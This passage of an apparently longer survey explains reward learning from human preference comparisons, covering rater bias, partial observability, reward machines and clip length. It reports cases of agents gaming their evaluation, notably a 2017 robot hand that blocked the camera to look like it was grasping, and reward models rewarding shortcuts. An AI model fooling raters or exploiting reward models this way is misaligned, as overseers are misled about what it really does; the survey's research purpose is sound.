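In the main experiments, the agents themselves had no memory. When Kim and colleagues gave them some history in an appendix experiment, average scores fell. With Preference Transformer, the average dropped from 49.35 to 37.79 in AntMaze and from 83.72 to 76.91 in locomotion. With the LSTM, it dropped from 24.29 to 19.96 in AntMaze and from 70.98 to 51.92 in locomotion, so Preference Transformer still scored higher on both. A few individual scores rose, including those of both models on one of the hopping datasets. Kim and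 colleagues suspect the learning algorithm caused the drop, because its designers assumed a Markovian problem and tuned its settings accordingly.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment is also a weak test of whether agents benefit from memory. The only history added was a single number, the model's predicted reward for the previous step. In the Key task, that number would be 0 on the way to the treasure whether or not the agent had the key. Early and colleagues gave their agents the reward model's entire hidden state, which does contain information about whether the agent has the key.

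### Simulated raters compared with people

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with a program that always picked the clip with the higher benchmark reward. The program and the human raters often disagreed. In one pair of clips, the program chose the robot that was closer to the goal, while the human rater chose the other because the closer one had flipped onto its back.

The choice of rater also affected which reward model looked best. With the program's labels, the LSTM scored 85.56 in locomotion and Preference Transformer scored 80.10. With human labels, the LSTM scored 70.98 and Preference Transformer scored 83.72. This reversal comes largely from one hopping dataset where Preference Transformer's results varied widely between runs, so it isn't strong evidence about the two models. But it shows how a team that tests only with simulated raters could choose the wrong design.

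Early and colleagues used a simulated rater, so they could compare every predicted reward with the true one and see in which tasks and at what noise levels their models failed. The results don't show that people judge trajectories the same way. The program kept perfect track of the key because it was written to, whereas a person might forget the key or might give the agent some credit for reaching the treasure without it. They also note that people find comparisons easier than numerical returns, can label far fewer trajectories than a program can, and make mistakes.

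With human labels, there is no list of correct rewards to check the model against. Kim and colleagues measured their agents by the benchmark's own reward. They also judged pairs of trajectories themselves, without knowing which model had trained which agent, and preferred the agents trained with Preference Transformer. Their labels partly followed rules. The AntMaze instructions told raters to mark down a robot that had fallen even if it was closer to the goal, which is why the human rater and the program disagreed about the flipped robot. The experiment shows that the model can learn from a few hundred careful human comparisons, but not what rule untrained raters would follow.

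### Memories that people can read

Early and colleagues could plot their models' hidden state because it consisted of two numbers. In the Key task, the points for "has key" and "no key" formed separate groups. A larger memory would be much harder to inspect. A reward machine avoids this problem because it is a short table of internal states and events, and a developer can check it for a row that rewards reaching the door without the key.

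Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, present an algorithm called REMAP that builds such a machine from comparisons. It extends L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. For the key and the door, it would work roughly like this:

1. REMAP submits pairs of event histories to a teacher, who says which one ends in the larger reward or that they are equal. "Key" and "door" are equal, since neither earns anything.
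2. It adds the same event to both histories. "Key, door" beats "door, door", so "key" and "door" must lead to different internal states, even though their rewards so far are the same.
3. Comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards. REMAP therefore treats the rewards as unknowns, collects the teacher's answers as constraints, and uses a solver to find values that satisfy them.
4. It shows the resulting machine to the teacher. If the machine is wrong, the teacher returns a history that it scores incorrectly, together with the correct reward, and the process continues.

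Hsiung and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the smallest correct machine, and that the number of comparisons it needs grows polynomially with the size of the machine and the length of the teacher's counterexamples. They tested it on 14 grid-world tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail to an office or collecting materials and making tools in the right order.

The proof assumes that the teacher can examine a proposed machine and find any error in it, which would be hard for a person. In an easier version, the teacher only checks a random sample of histories. The machine is then probably approximately correct, meaning that with high probability it scores most histories correctly. By Hsiung and colleagues' formula, being 95% sure that at most 5% of histories are scored incorrectly takes 74 samples in the first round of checking and 199 in the tenth. In 100 runs per task, the share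 of fully correct machines approached 100% as the samples grew. The teacher was always a program that gave consistent answers. When human raters contradict themselves, there may be no values that satisfy all the constraints. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent teachers to future work.

Topper and colleagues infer reward machines from an expert's demonstrations. They assume that the expert usually picks good actions but sometimes errs, with better actions exponentially more likely, so they can calculate how probable the expert's actions would be under any candidate machine. They combine this probability with a preference for simple machines, in which most events earn no reward and leave the internal state unchanged. Even small grid worlds have millions of candidate machines, so the researchers search by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts many that reduce the score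 early on but fewer later.

In one test, weak coffee at the office earned a reward of 1 and strong coffee earned 2. The researchers supplied 300 demonstrations of 100 steps each and the list of possible reward values. The noisy expert averaged 1.37 per attempt, and an agent trained on the inferred machine earned the full 2.0. Because the method learns from an expert's actions, it also avoids the question of what a rater can see.

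The reward machines that these two methods learn, like all reward machines, need a separate component to recognize events. In a grid world, the simulator does this without error, but for a video game or a robot, a developer would first have to list the events that might matter. If the list leaves out an event that raters care about, the machine's rewards can't depend on it. An LSTM or a transformer can learn to respond to things that no developer thought to list, but it is much harder to find out what those things are.

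### High accuracy from the wrong features

A reward model can also predict the raters' choices well for reasons that have little to do with the task. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated raters on three tasks: touching a target with a robot arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They first gave the reward models every feature needed to work out the true reward and more than 52,000 comparisons per task.

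The learned rewards predicted 93% to 98% of new comparisons correctly. Agents trained on them succeeded in 10% of attempts at touching the target, 60% at feeding and 1% at scratching, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for agents trained on the true reward. The learning algorithm didn't cause these failures, because the learned rewards were higher for the failing agents than for those trained on the true reward. In the target task, the average learned reward was 45.0 for an arm that just spun around and 3.4 for the agent trained on the true reward.

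In nearly all of the feeding task's training data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the reward model learned to use the signed difference. The two agree while the spoon is in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. An agent trained on this learned reward moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head, where the reward model had almost no data.

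Tien and colleagues then removed the model's input features that had no influence on the true reward, such as the arm's joint angles in the target task, and this greatly improved the agents. The more of these features they left in, the worse the agents did. They also found that misidentification can get worse when the true reward depends on features that the model doesn't receive, a form of partial observability.

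The key-and-door game suggests why. Suppose the reward model can't detect whether the agent has the key, but the key lies south of the door, so agents carrying it usually arrive from the south. The model can then improve its accuracy by rewarding arrivals from the south. It will do well on held-out clips from the same agents, but the next agent can earn the reward without the key by walking around to the south side.

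A memory that records the key removes the reason for this shortcut, but it also gives the model more features it could misuse. A Lunar Lander state has eight numbers, and a history of 100 states has 800. In Early and colleagues' Key task, the learned memory also grouped trajectories by horizontal position, which reflected the agent's two starting areas but has no bearing on whether the agent has the key. This did no visible harm, but good predictions on held-out trajectories are not enough to show that a model remembers the right things. Checking that requires training an agent on the reward.

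Later work tries to steer reward models away from such shortcuts. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, by Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, uses the model's uncertainty to choose which further comparisons to request. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds a written reason to the preferences and trains the model to rely on features related to that reason. A reason such as "It had the key" gives the model far more information than a choice between two clips. But a rater who never saw the agent pick up the key would have to guess the reason, and the model would learn from that guess.

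## How raters explain behavior whose causes are hidden

When a clip leaves something out, raters guess what happened, and an agent can learn whatever makes them guess favorably. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the comparison method that Christiano and colleagues developed, gives an early example. Raters compared short video clips of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping on screen even though it wasn't holding anything.

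When raters compared the robot's behavior, they preferred positions that looked like grasps, so training made those positions more frequent. This fits Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation, although the robot didn't need any notion of a rater. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for raters to judge depth.

This is one anecdote, and OpenAI doesn't report how often the hand did this, how many raters made the mistake, or how well the hand grasped after the lines were added. But the mistake is easy to understand, because a hand that seems to be holding something usually is. People routinely explain movement by inferring an ordinary cause, and psychologists have measured how they do it.

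### Inferring goals and beliefs from movement

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people short animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, which has two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had at first believed the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot, although no Mexican truck ever appeared.

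"Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states to others. Baker and colleagues' Bayesian theory-of-mind model treats it as planning in reverse. The model assumes an agent much like the ones Kaelbling and colleagues describe, which updates its beliefs with whatever is in its line of sight and then takes an efficient route to what it wants. Given the route, the model computes which beliefs and desires would have made that route likely. For a single action $A$, the calculation is

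$$\Pr(B,D,P,S\mid A)\propto \Pr(A\mid B_1,D)\,\Pr(B_1\mid P,B_0)\,\Pr(P\mid S)\,\Pr(B_0,D,S).$$

Here $S$ is the situation, $P$ is what the agent perceives in it, $D$ is what the agent wants, and $B$ is what it believes, with $B_0$ before looking and $B_1$ after. From right to left, the factors are the observer's initial assumptions, the chance that the agent would see $P$ in that situation, the change this would make to its beliefs, and the chance that it would then act as it did. In this model the agent sometimes chooses badly, but better actions are more likely.

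In the first experiment, 16 people watched the animations and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. Across 73 scenarios, the correlation between the model's predictions and the average ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 is a perfect match. A simplified model, in which the student always knew where the trucks were, reached 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A formula based only on the direction of movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62).

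In the second experiment, which is closer to what a rater faces, Baker and colleagues hid the food carts from 176 participants and showed them only the path of someone who could see the carts along the way. Participants rated how likely each of six cart arrangements was. The model's correlation with their ratings was again 0.91, while the three simpler models' correlations were between 0.46 and 0.63. So people can work out what someone else saw from the path that person took.

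The participants had a lot of help, though. In the first experiment, the screen displayed the student's line of sight at every step. In the second, the instructions gave the person's order of preference and explained that he would keep searching until he found the best cart that was open. Baker and colleagues also left five scenarios out of the first analysis because they didn't fit a rational agent. A rater judging an agent in training can't take any of this for granted, because the rater has to decide whether the agent is acting sensibly. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume rationality even in settings where it doesn't hold.

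### How a missing cause changes the rating

The same calculation applies to the lava tunnel. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that lava blocks the short tunnel in one of eight attempts, and that the rater considers two explanations equally likely. Either the agent "avoids lava" and takes the long tunnel only when lava blocks the short one, or it "wastes time" and picks a tunnel at random.

A rater who saw the lava at 0:40 knows that an agent that avoids lava would certainly turn right, while one that wastes time would turn right half the time. After the right turn, the probability of "avoids lava" is

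$$\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.5}\approx 67\%.$$

For a rater who has only the clip from 2:05 to 2:15, an agent that avoids lava would turn right in just one attempt out of eight, so the probability is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.125}{0.5\times 0.125+0.5\times 0.5}=20\%.$$

Both raters started at 50% and watched the same turn, but one counts it in the agent's favor and the other counts it against the agent. For the rater with the short clip, the turn also raises the probability of lava in the cave from 12.5% to 30%. This is the same probability as in the original example, so it leads to the same 40% chance of preferring the detour to standing still.

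The result depends heavily on how much the rater trusted the agent beforehand:

| What the rater saw | Initial probability of "avoids lava" | Probability of "avoids lava" after the turn | Probability of lava | Chance of preferring the detour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The lava and the turn | 50% | 67% | 100% | 73% |
| Only the turn | 50% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Only the turn | 90% | 69% | 73% | 61% |

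A trusting rater therefore comes closer to the correct rating without seeing any more of the cave. But the agent that never looked left produces an identical clip and gets the same 61%. Raters were similarly generous to the grasping hand. Telling raters that the agent is competent would probably raise ratings for good and bad decisions alike.

### What people assume a robot can see

To explain an agent's behavior, a rater also needs to know what the agent could perceive. Two studies with robots tested this directly.

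In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) ran four experiments in which a total of 155 participants watched videos of a humanoid robot. An experimenter put a ball in one of two baskets, drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket. The robot then had to point to the ball. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at before the robot moved, which indicated where they expected it to point.

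When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 participants whose gaze indicated a prediction expected the robot to point to the old basket, as a person would. When the curtain was transparent, the 10 participants who gave a prediction split six to four. In another version, the baskets made distinctive noises behind an opaque curtain, and all eight participants who gave a prediction assumed that the robot had heard the ball move.

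Thellman and Ziemke showed participants a robot that behaved as if its vision were the opposite of a human's. It pointed to the right basket if the curtain had been opaque and the wrong one if it had been transparent. Participants' predictions were correct 26% of the time on the first trial, 64% on the second and between 69% and 75% on the last three, so people learned quickly from watching the robot act. Telling people what the robot could perceive was less clearly useful. Those who were told made 63% correct predictions, compared with 44% for those who weren't. With only 74 predictions, that difference wasn't statistically significant overall, though it was for the opaque curtain alone.

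Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, tested whether people could judge what a real robot could see. Its camera covered about 54 degrees horizontally, while a person's view covers more than 180. The 41 participants, all aged 18 to 30 and from one university, sat across from the robot while assembling a model airplane. For each part or tool they needed, they judged whether the robot could see it and hand it over. They were right 66% of the time, which was not conclusively better than chance. When a headset marked the limits of the robot's view on the table, accuracy rose to 95%.

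Participants' confidence hardly changed, averaging 5.7 out of 7 without markings and 5.9 with the limits marked on the table. If the same holds for raters of game agents, asking how sure they are won't help much to identify ratings based on a wrong idea of what the agent saw.

There is also evidence from the reverse case, in which a robot has to interpret human behavior. In *Understanding and Imitating Human-Robot Motion with Restricted Visual Fields*, Bhatt, Zhen and colleagues (2024) had people steer through a cluttered scene with a limited field of view and range. The researchers could predict the movements better when they modeled what each person could see separately from how that person chose a route. This suggests that a reward model might also benefit from information about the agent's field of view, although the study didn't test a reward model.

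Thellman and Ziemke asked people to predict where a robot would point, and Wang and colleagues asked what a robot could see. Neither team asked participants how well the robot had done, so the effect on reward labels is an inference, though it seems fairly safe in simple cases. If a rater thinks the agent saw a patch of lava that was outside its camera's view, the rater will probably treat walking into it as recklessness rather than bad luck. A direct test would have two groups rate the same clips, with only one group also seeing what the agent saw.

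### Raters who know more than the agent

A rater with the overhead map of the cave knows that the lava has drained away, but the agent doesn't. To judge the agent's detour fairly, the rater has to ignore the map. Psychologists have studied several ways people fail to do this, mostly in studies where people judge other people.

These studies report effects as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve and $d$ is 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other about 56% of the time. At a $d$ of 1, the figure is 76%.

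The *curse of knowledge* is the tendency to let one's own knowledge influence judgments of what somebody else believes. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) describes an experiment in which participants read about a girl named Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all the containers. Participants who knew that the violin was in the red container, which now stood where the blue one had been, estimated on average a 34% chance that Vicki would look there first. Those who knew only that the violin had been moved estimated 23% for the same container.

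That difference corresponds to a $d$ of 0.47. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven larger experiments, which gave a combined estimate of 0.20. They also question whether the task measures egocentric thinking, because in two of the experiments people rated the red container higher even when they knew the violin was in the purple one. Samuel (2022), in *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?*, used a similar story about a ball. People who knew only that the ball had moved gave more probability to boxes the story never mentioned than did people who knew where it was. Samuel suggests that egocentric errors may be more common when people have to deliberate under uncertainty.

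*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an outcome as more probable after learning that it happened. Fischhoff described it in 1975, and replications of his work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues, in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated one of his experiments with 890 people and found the bias. They also repeated a related 1977 study with 608 people. FORRT's replication database entry, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, gives an average $d$ of 0.40 for that study. However, Seda and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), repeated the 1975 experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. Their combined estimate across all comparisons was 0.12.

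There is stronger support for *outcome bias*, which means rating the same decision more favorably when it happens to turn out well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey in which people rate medical decisions. The original had 20 participants, who each rated two versions of a decision, one that ended well and one that ended badly. Its effect sizes were between 0.21 and 0.53, and some participants gave both versions the same rating because they remembered their earlier answer. Aiyer and colleagues showed the two versions to different people, with 692 participants in total, and found effect sizes of 0.77 to 1.1. Even among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the effect size was 0.64.

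If these results carry over to embodied agents, a rater with the overhead map will mark down the detour mainly because it turned out to be unnecessary, and less because the rater mistakenly believes the agent knew the lava had drained. Telling raters to ignore the outcome might not be enough, because it strongly affected even people who already thought they should ignore it. But the participants in these experiments judged medical decisions, historical events and a girl looking for her violin, and people may be more or less forgiving of a robot.

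### Two doors

In another invented game, an agent stands in front of two closed doors. The game puts treasure behind one of them at random, and the agent can't tell which. The rater can see both rooms. The agent opens the left door, finds the treasure and gets a 1. The same decision would have earned a 0 if the treasure had been on the right, so the rater is rewarding luck.

Over many attempts, both doors earn an average reward of 0.5 as long as the treasure is behind each equally often, so the agent has no reason to favor either. With few labels, the averages are unreliable. If raters judge ten attempts at the left door, there is a 17% chance that at least seven will find the treasure. With a thousand attempts, the chance of a success rate of at least 70% is practically zero.

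Outcome-based ratings can teach the agent to look before it chooses. Suppose the agent can look through a window to see where the treasure is. Looking always earns 0.9 because it takes time, while a guess earns 1 if lucky and 0 if not, or 0.5 on average. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who judges by results prefers a lucky guess to looking 52% of the time, because it was faster, and prefers looking to an unlucky guess 71% of the time. With equal numbers of lucky and unlucky guesses, looking wins about 59% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it higher than guessing.

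This works only if the clips are balanced. If a developer shows raters only the attempts that ended with treasure, the raters prefer lucky guesses in slightly more than half of the comparisons, and the agent learns not to look.

Comparisons can also mislead when success is rare but valuable. Suppose one door always gives a reward of 0.4, while a riskier door gives 10 in one attempt out of ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1. A rater who judges single attempts almost always prefers the risky door when it succeeds, but only 40% of the time when it fails, which comes to 46% overall. A reward model that sees only which door the agent chose will rank the risky door lower despite its higher average reward, and collecting more labels won't correct the ranking.

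A small set of labels has another danger when the rater knows something that the reward model doesn't. The rater's scores depend on where the treasure is, but the reward model sees only the agent's side of the doors. It may then latch onto an irrelevant detail that happens to fit the scores. For example, suppose the game hangs a torch beside one of the doors at random. In eight attempts, the chance that the torch is always beside the treasure or always beside the empty room is $2\times(1/2)^8$, or 1 in 128. That seems unlikely, but a scene can have many such details. With a hundred independent ones, the chance that at least one of them fits all eight scores perfectly is

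$$1-\left(\frac{127}{128}\right)^{100}\approx 54\%.$$

With 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.02%. This calculation treats the details of a scene as a hundred independent coin tosses, which they aren't in real scenes. Some reward models will also favor simpler explanations or spread their weight over several details. But the calculation shows why a few dozen labels can be enough when the reward model's input includes the cause of the ratings, and far too few when it doesn't.

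Real ratings are less consistent than the ones in this example. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examines feedback from 50 people on a bowling game, a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. Stretches of play that looked nearly identical received very different scores at different times, even within one trajectory. The paper treats this as strong evidence that human feedback is inconsistent. Some of the differences might instead reflect earlier events that the rater remembered but the short stretch didn't show. Either way, when labels vary this much, a coincidental detail like the torch can look convincing without fitting every score.

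More labels will expose a coincidence if the game keeps moving the torch, but they won't help with a pattern that runs through all the data, as with Tien and colleagues' feeding robot, whose spoon nearly always approached from the front. If the level designer always hangs the torch beside the treasure, a reward model can't learn from the ratings which one the rater cares about. The developer would have to move the torch or include the treasure in the reward model's input.

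## How long a clip raters should see

In the cave with the lava, the agent sees the blocked tunnel at 0:40 and turns away from it at 2:10. A clip that contains both moments has to last at least 90 seconds, but researchers who train agents on comparisons have mostly shown raters clips of one to three seconds.

Short clips produce far more labels per hour of viewing. A rater who watches the two clips of a pair one after the other can compare at most 900 pairs of 2-second clips in an hour, 60 pairs of 30-second clips or 20 pairs of 90-second clips. Allowing two seconds for each decision narrows the gap a little, to 600 pairs of 2-second clips or 58 pairs of 30-second clips. Playing both clips side by side would raise all of these figures, but the rater would have to watch two things at once.

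Short clips also narrow down which behavior a label refers to. When a rater prefers one 2-second clip to another, whatever the rater liked happened within those two seconds. With 30-second clips, the reward model needs many labels to learn which part mattered.

However, a 2-second clip can't show a cue that the agent saw 30 seconds earlier. If the agent acted because of that cue, the rater has to guess at it, so all 900 labels collected in an hour would be guesses. The right clip length therefore depends on how far back the reasons for an agent's actions lie. A second may be enough for balancing a pole.

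### The 2017 clips

Christiano and colleagues used clips of 1.5 seconds for simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari games. They found that raters needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, so shortening the clips would have saved little time. With longer clips, the time per comparison grew roughly in proportion to clip length. They tried to pick the shortest length in this proportional range.

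Christiano and colleagues also report that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as they did, with less than ten times as much human time.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested whether clips were necessary by cutting them down to single frames on the robot tasks. Performance was much worse, and the paper estimates that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. It didn't run the test on Atari, where the reward model always reads four frames at once.

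Clips likely did better in this test because a comparison of two clips covers dozens of moments, while a comparison of two frames covers only two. The advantage can't be due to people misreading still images, since the labels came from a program that knew the true reward. The gap might be wider with human raters, because a still image doesn't show which way a robot is moving.

In the game *Q\*bert*, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge. They had asked raters to play each game for five minutes beforehand, but that wouldn't show raters what happened just before a clip.

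Their instructions told raters to ignore anything outside the clip: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Raters were not to consider how the agent had got into its situation, and they were to treat a clip that began after the agent had died as average play. Rules like these probably make labels more consistent. But in the cave, a rater who follows them has to give the same rating to the agent that saw the lava and the agent that never looked.

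### Clip lengths since 2017

Later experiments have mostly used short clips. *PEBBLE* (2021) introduced an algorithm that learns from fewer comparisons, and *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for such algorithms. *STAIR* (2025) addresses tasks with several stages, such as reaching for an object and then moving it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies whether researchers can steer how people compare clips.

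| Work | Clip length | Rater |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 1.5 seconds (robots), 1.7 seconds (Atari) | Mostly contractors |
| *PEBBLE*, human experiments | 1 second | The researchers |
| Lee and colleagues | 50 steps (walking), 25 steps (robot arm) | A program |
| Preference Transformer | 3 seconds | The researchers |
| *STAIR*, which clip is better | About 1 second | The researchers |
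| *STAIR*, whether both clips show the same stage | About 2 seconds | The researchers |
| *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* | Up to 3 actions | Study participants |

In many of these experiments, the researchers rated the clips themselves. They knew the tasks well, so they could probably understand a one-second clip more easily than a newcomer could.

A longer clip only helps if the rater remembers its beginning. Lee and colleagues included a simulated "myopic" rater that gives more weight to recent steps. It compares clips of $H$ steps by the weighted sum

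$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s_t,a_t),\qquad \gamma=0.9.$$

This rater gives the last step full weight and each earlier step 90% of the weight of the step after it. In a 50-step clip, the first step has only 0.6% of the weight of the last, and the final ten steps carry 65% of the total. Extending a clip backward from 25 to 50 steps hardly changes the judgment, because the added steps carry only 7% of the total weight. If the agent picked up the key at the start, the pickup would count for almost nothing.

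Lee and colleagues chose the 0.9 themselves and didn't measure it in people. A person can presumably remember the start of a one-second clip, so the assumption seems too strong at the lengths in common use. It may be more realistic for clips that last minutes. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still applies this kind of weighting to simulated labels, along with four other kinds of imperfection.

### What a choice between two clips means

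A clip also cuts off what happens next. The usual Bradley-Terry formula leaves this out, because it compares only the rewards inside the two clips. Suppose points in a game arrive at random, once every 20 seconds on average. In 82% of pairs of 2-second clips, neither clip would contain any points, and the pair would count as a tie under the formula. With 30-second clips, this would happen in only 5% of pairs. But a person watching a soccer game can often tell which team is doing better without seeing a goal.

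Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions in a clip were. They measure this by *regret*, the amount by which the agent's choices fell short of the best ones available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that an agent could still collect from state $s$ if it always chose well. For a clip that starts in $s_0$, ends in $s_T$ and has summed reward $R$, the regret is

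$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_0)-\big(R+V^*(s_T)\big).$$

This version assumes that actions have predictable results. To predict a rater's choice, Knox and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry formula but replace the difference in summed reward with the difference in regret:

$$ P_{\text{regret}}(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}_B-\text{regret}_A)}}.$$

In one example from Knox and colleagues, two cars are near a brick wall. The first car starts out safe and speeds toward the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. The second starts out on course for a crash and avoids it with only a scrape. Suppose, for illustration, that a scrape carries a penalty of 1 and a crash a penalty of 5.

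- The first car's summed reward is 0. It started with a value of 0 and ended with a value of −5, so its regret is $0-(0-5)=5$.
- The second car's summed reward is −1. A scrape was the best it could hope for, so it started with a value of −1 and ended with a value of 0. Its regret is $-1-(-1+0)=0$.

A rater who judged by summed reward would prefer the second car only 27% of the time, compared with 99% for a rater who judged by regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would also choose the second car.

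*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) offers a third account, in which people add their estimate of the final state's value to the summed reward. Unlike regret, this sum doesn't account for where the clip started. Suppose two robots have to reach a goal, and each step has a reward of -1. One starts 20 steps away and takes two steps toward the goal. The other starts three steps away and takes two steps in the wrong direction.

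| Probability that the rater prefers | Summed reward | Regret | Summed reward plus final value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The scraped car to the car about to crash | 27% | 99% | 98% |
| The distant robot to the nearby one | 50% | 98% | Almost 0% |

The distant robot made better decisions, but the nearby one is still in a better position. A rater could reasonably choose either, depending on the instructions.

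Knox and colleagues tested their account on people's choices in a grid world. Regret predicted these choices better than summed reward did, and reward functions fitted with the regret formula produced agents that agreed better with human preferences. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips on a screen that also showed each clip's summed reward to guide close calls. For some kinds of pairs, most volunteers still chose the clip with the lower sum because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This is evidence against summed reward as an explanation of their choices, but it doesn't show that they judged by regret.

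Regret also poses a problem when the rater's view is partial. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognize good decisions. A rater who doesn't know about the lava will judge the detour as if the short tunnel were open, and will wrongly assign it regret.

Luck can also make a good decision look bad. Knox and colleagues therefore extend regret so that luck cancels out. By this measure, buying a winning lottery ticket is as poor a decision as buying a losing one. The experiments on outcome bias suggest that people don't judge this way. Knox and colleagues' human data can't show whether they do, because actions in the study's grid world always had predictable results. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the rating screen can influence which they use.

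The choice of account affects what the reward model learns. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many researchers fit real human preferences with summed reward. If people judge by regret, the model's scores will reflect how much worse each action was than the best available one. In the key-and-door game, walking away from the door to fetch the key would then get a top score, even though it earns nothing by itself. To score that step correctly, the reward model needs to know whether the agent already has the key.

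### Clips of equal length

Summed reward has a further problem if all clips have the same length, because adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the agent's behavior without changing the predicted preferences. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the totals of any two clips by the same amount, but the agent now gains 1 point per step and has a reason never to reach the goal.

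Knox and colleagues prove that when attempts can vary in length, even unlimited labels may not be enough to recover a suitable reward function from preferences based on summed reward. Recovery can also fail if clips contain only a single step. Their regret model, by contrast, always recovers a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, provided that the preferences follow regret and cover every possible pair of clips.

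One remedy is to include clips that end early. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* includes some pairs that compare a three-action clip with one in which the agent finishes sooner. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by not using variable-length episodes, though they did so because the end of an episode can reveal information about the task.

### Searching for the best length

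*SP3O* (2026) analyzes clip length mathematically, assuming a rater can watch a fixed total of $N$ steps. If each clip has $L$ steps, the rater can watch $N/(2L)$ pairs. For example, 6,000 steps are enough for 300 pairs of 10-step clips or 30 pairs of 100-step clips.

The analysis assumes raters consider how promising a clip's final state is, but estimate this imperfectly. With very short clips, their choices depend heavily on this estimate, which leaves an error that doesn't go away. With longer clips, the estimate matters less because discounting reduces the weight of what comes after the clip. However, there are fewer clips and their total rewards vary more, so the averages are noisier. The best length balances the two errors.

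This analysis covers only raters' errors about what happens after the clip, but the lava came earlier. Not knowing about earlier events would be another reason to use longer clips, and its effect wouldn't decline smoothly with length. A clip ending at the turn would still miss the lava if it were 80 seconds long but would show it at 95.

Experiments with simulated raters mostly show that very short clips are a poor choice. In tests of *PEBBLE* on a four-legged walking robot, longer segments gave better results than single steps. As in the 2017 test, a program labeled the segments using the true reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) also varied segment length on a drawer-opening task, but kept the number of comparisons at 10,000. When the number of labels is fixed, longer clips add footage, so this kind of test can't identify the best clip length for a given amount of rater time.

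Few studies, even recent ones, test clip length with human raters. *STAIR* used two lengths, but for different questions, so its results don't isolate the effect of length. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people who weren't authors each compared 50 pairs of clips on each of two robot-arm tasks, but this tested a learning algorithm, not clip length. The most direct human evidence is still from Christiano and colleagues, who describe how rating time grew with clip length but don't report how well raters agreed at each length.

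A better experiment would cut the same recordings into clips of, say, 2, 10 and 30 seconds and have a separate group of raters label each length for the same number of hours. The researchers could then compare agreement between raters, time per label and the agents trained on each set of labels. They would need at least one task in which the reason for an action comes well before the action. Otherwise, the short clips could do better only because they left out nothing important.

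### Marking moments in whole episodes

Raters can also watch an entire episode and still give feedback on particular moments. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) used this approach in a simulated 3D playhouse. In each five-minute episode, one player gave instructions or asked questions, and another, often an agent, carried them out or answered.

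They had considered asking people to compare episodes, but the episodes differed too much in their rooms, conversations and tasks. Even from the same starting point, two long interactions can soon become impossible to compare. They therefore compared moments within a single episode:

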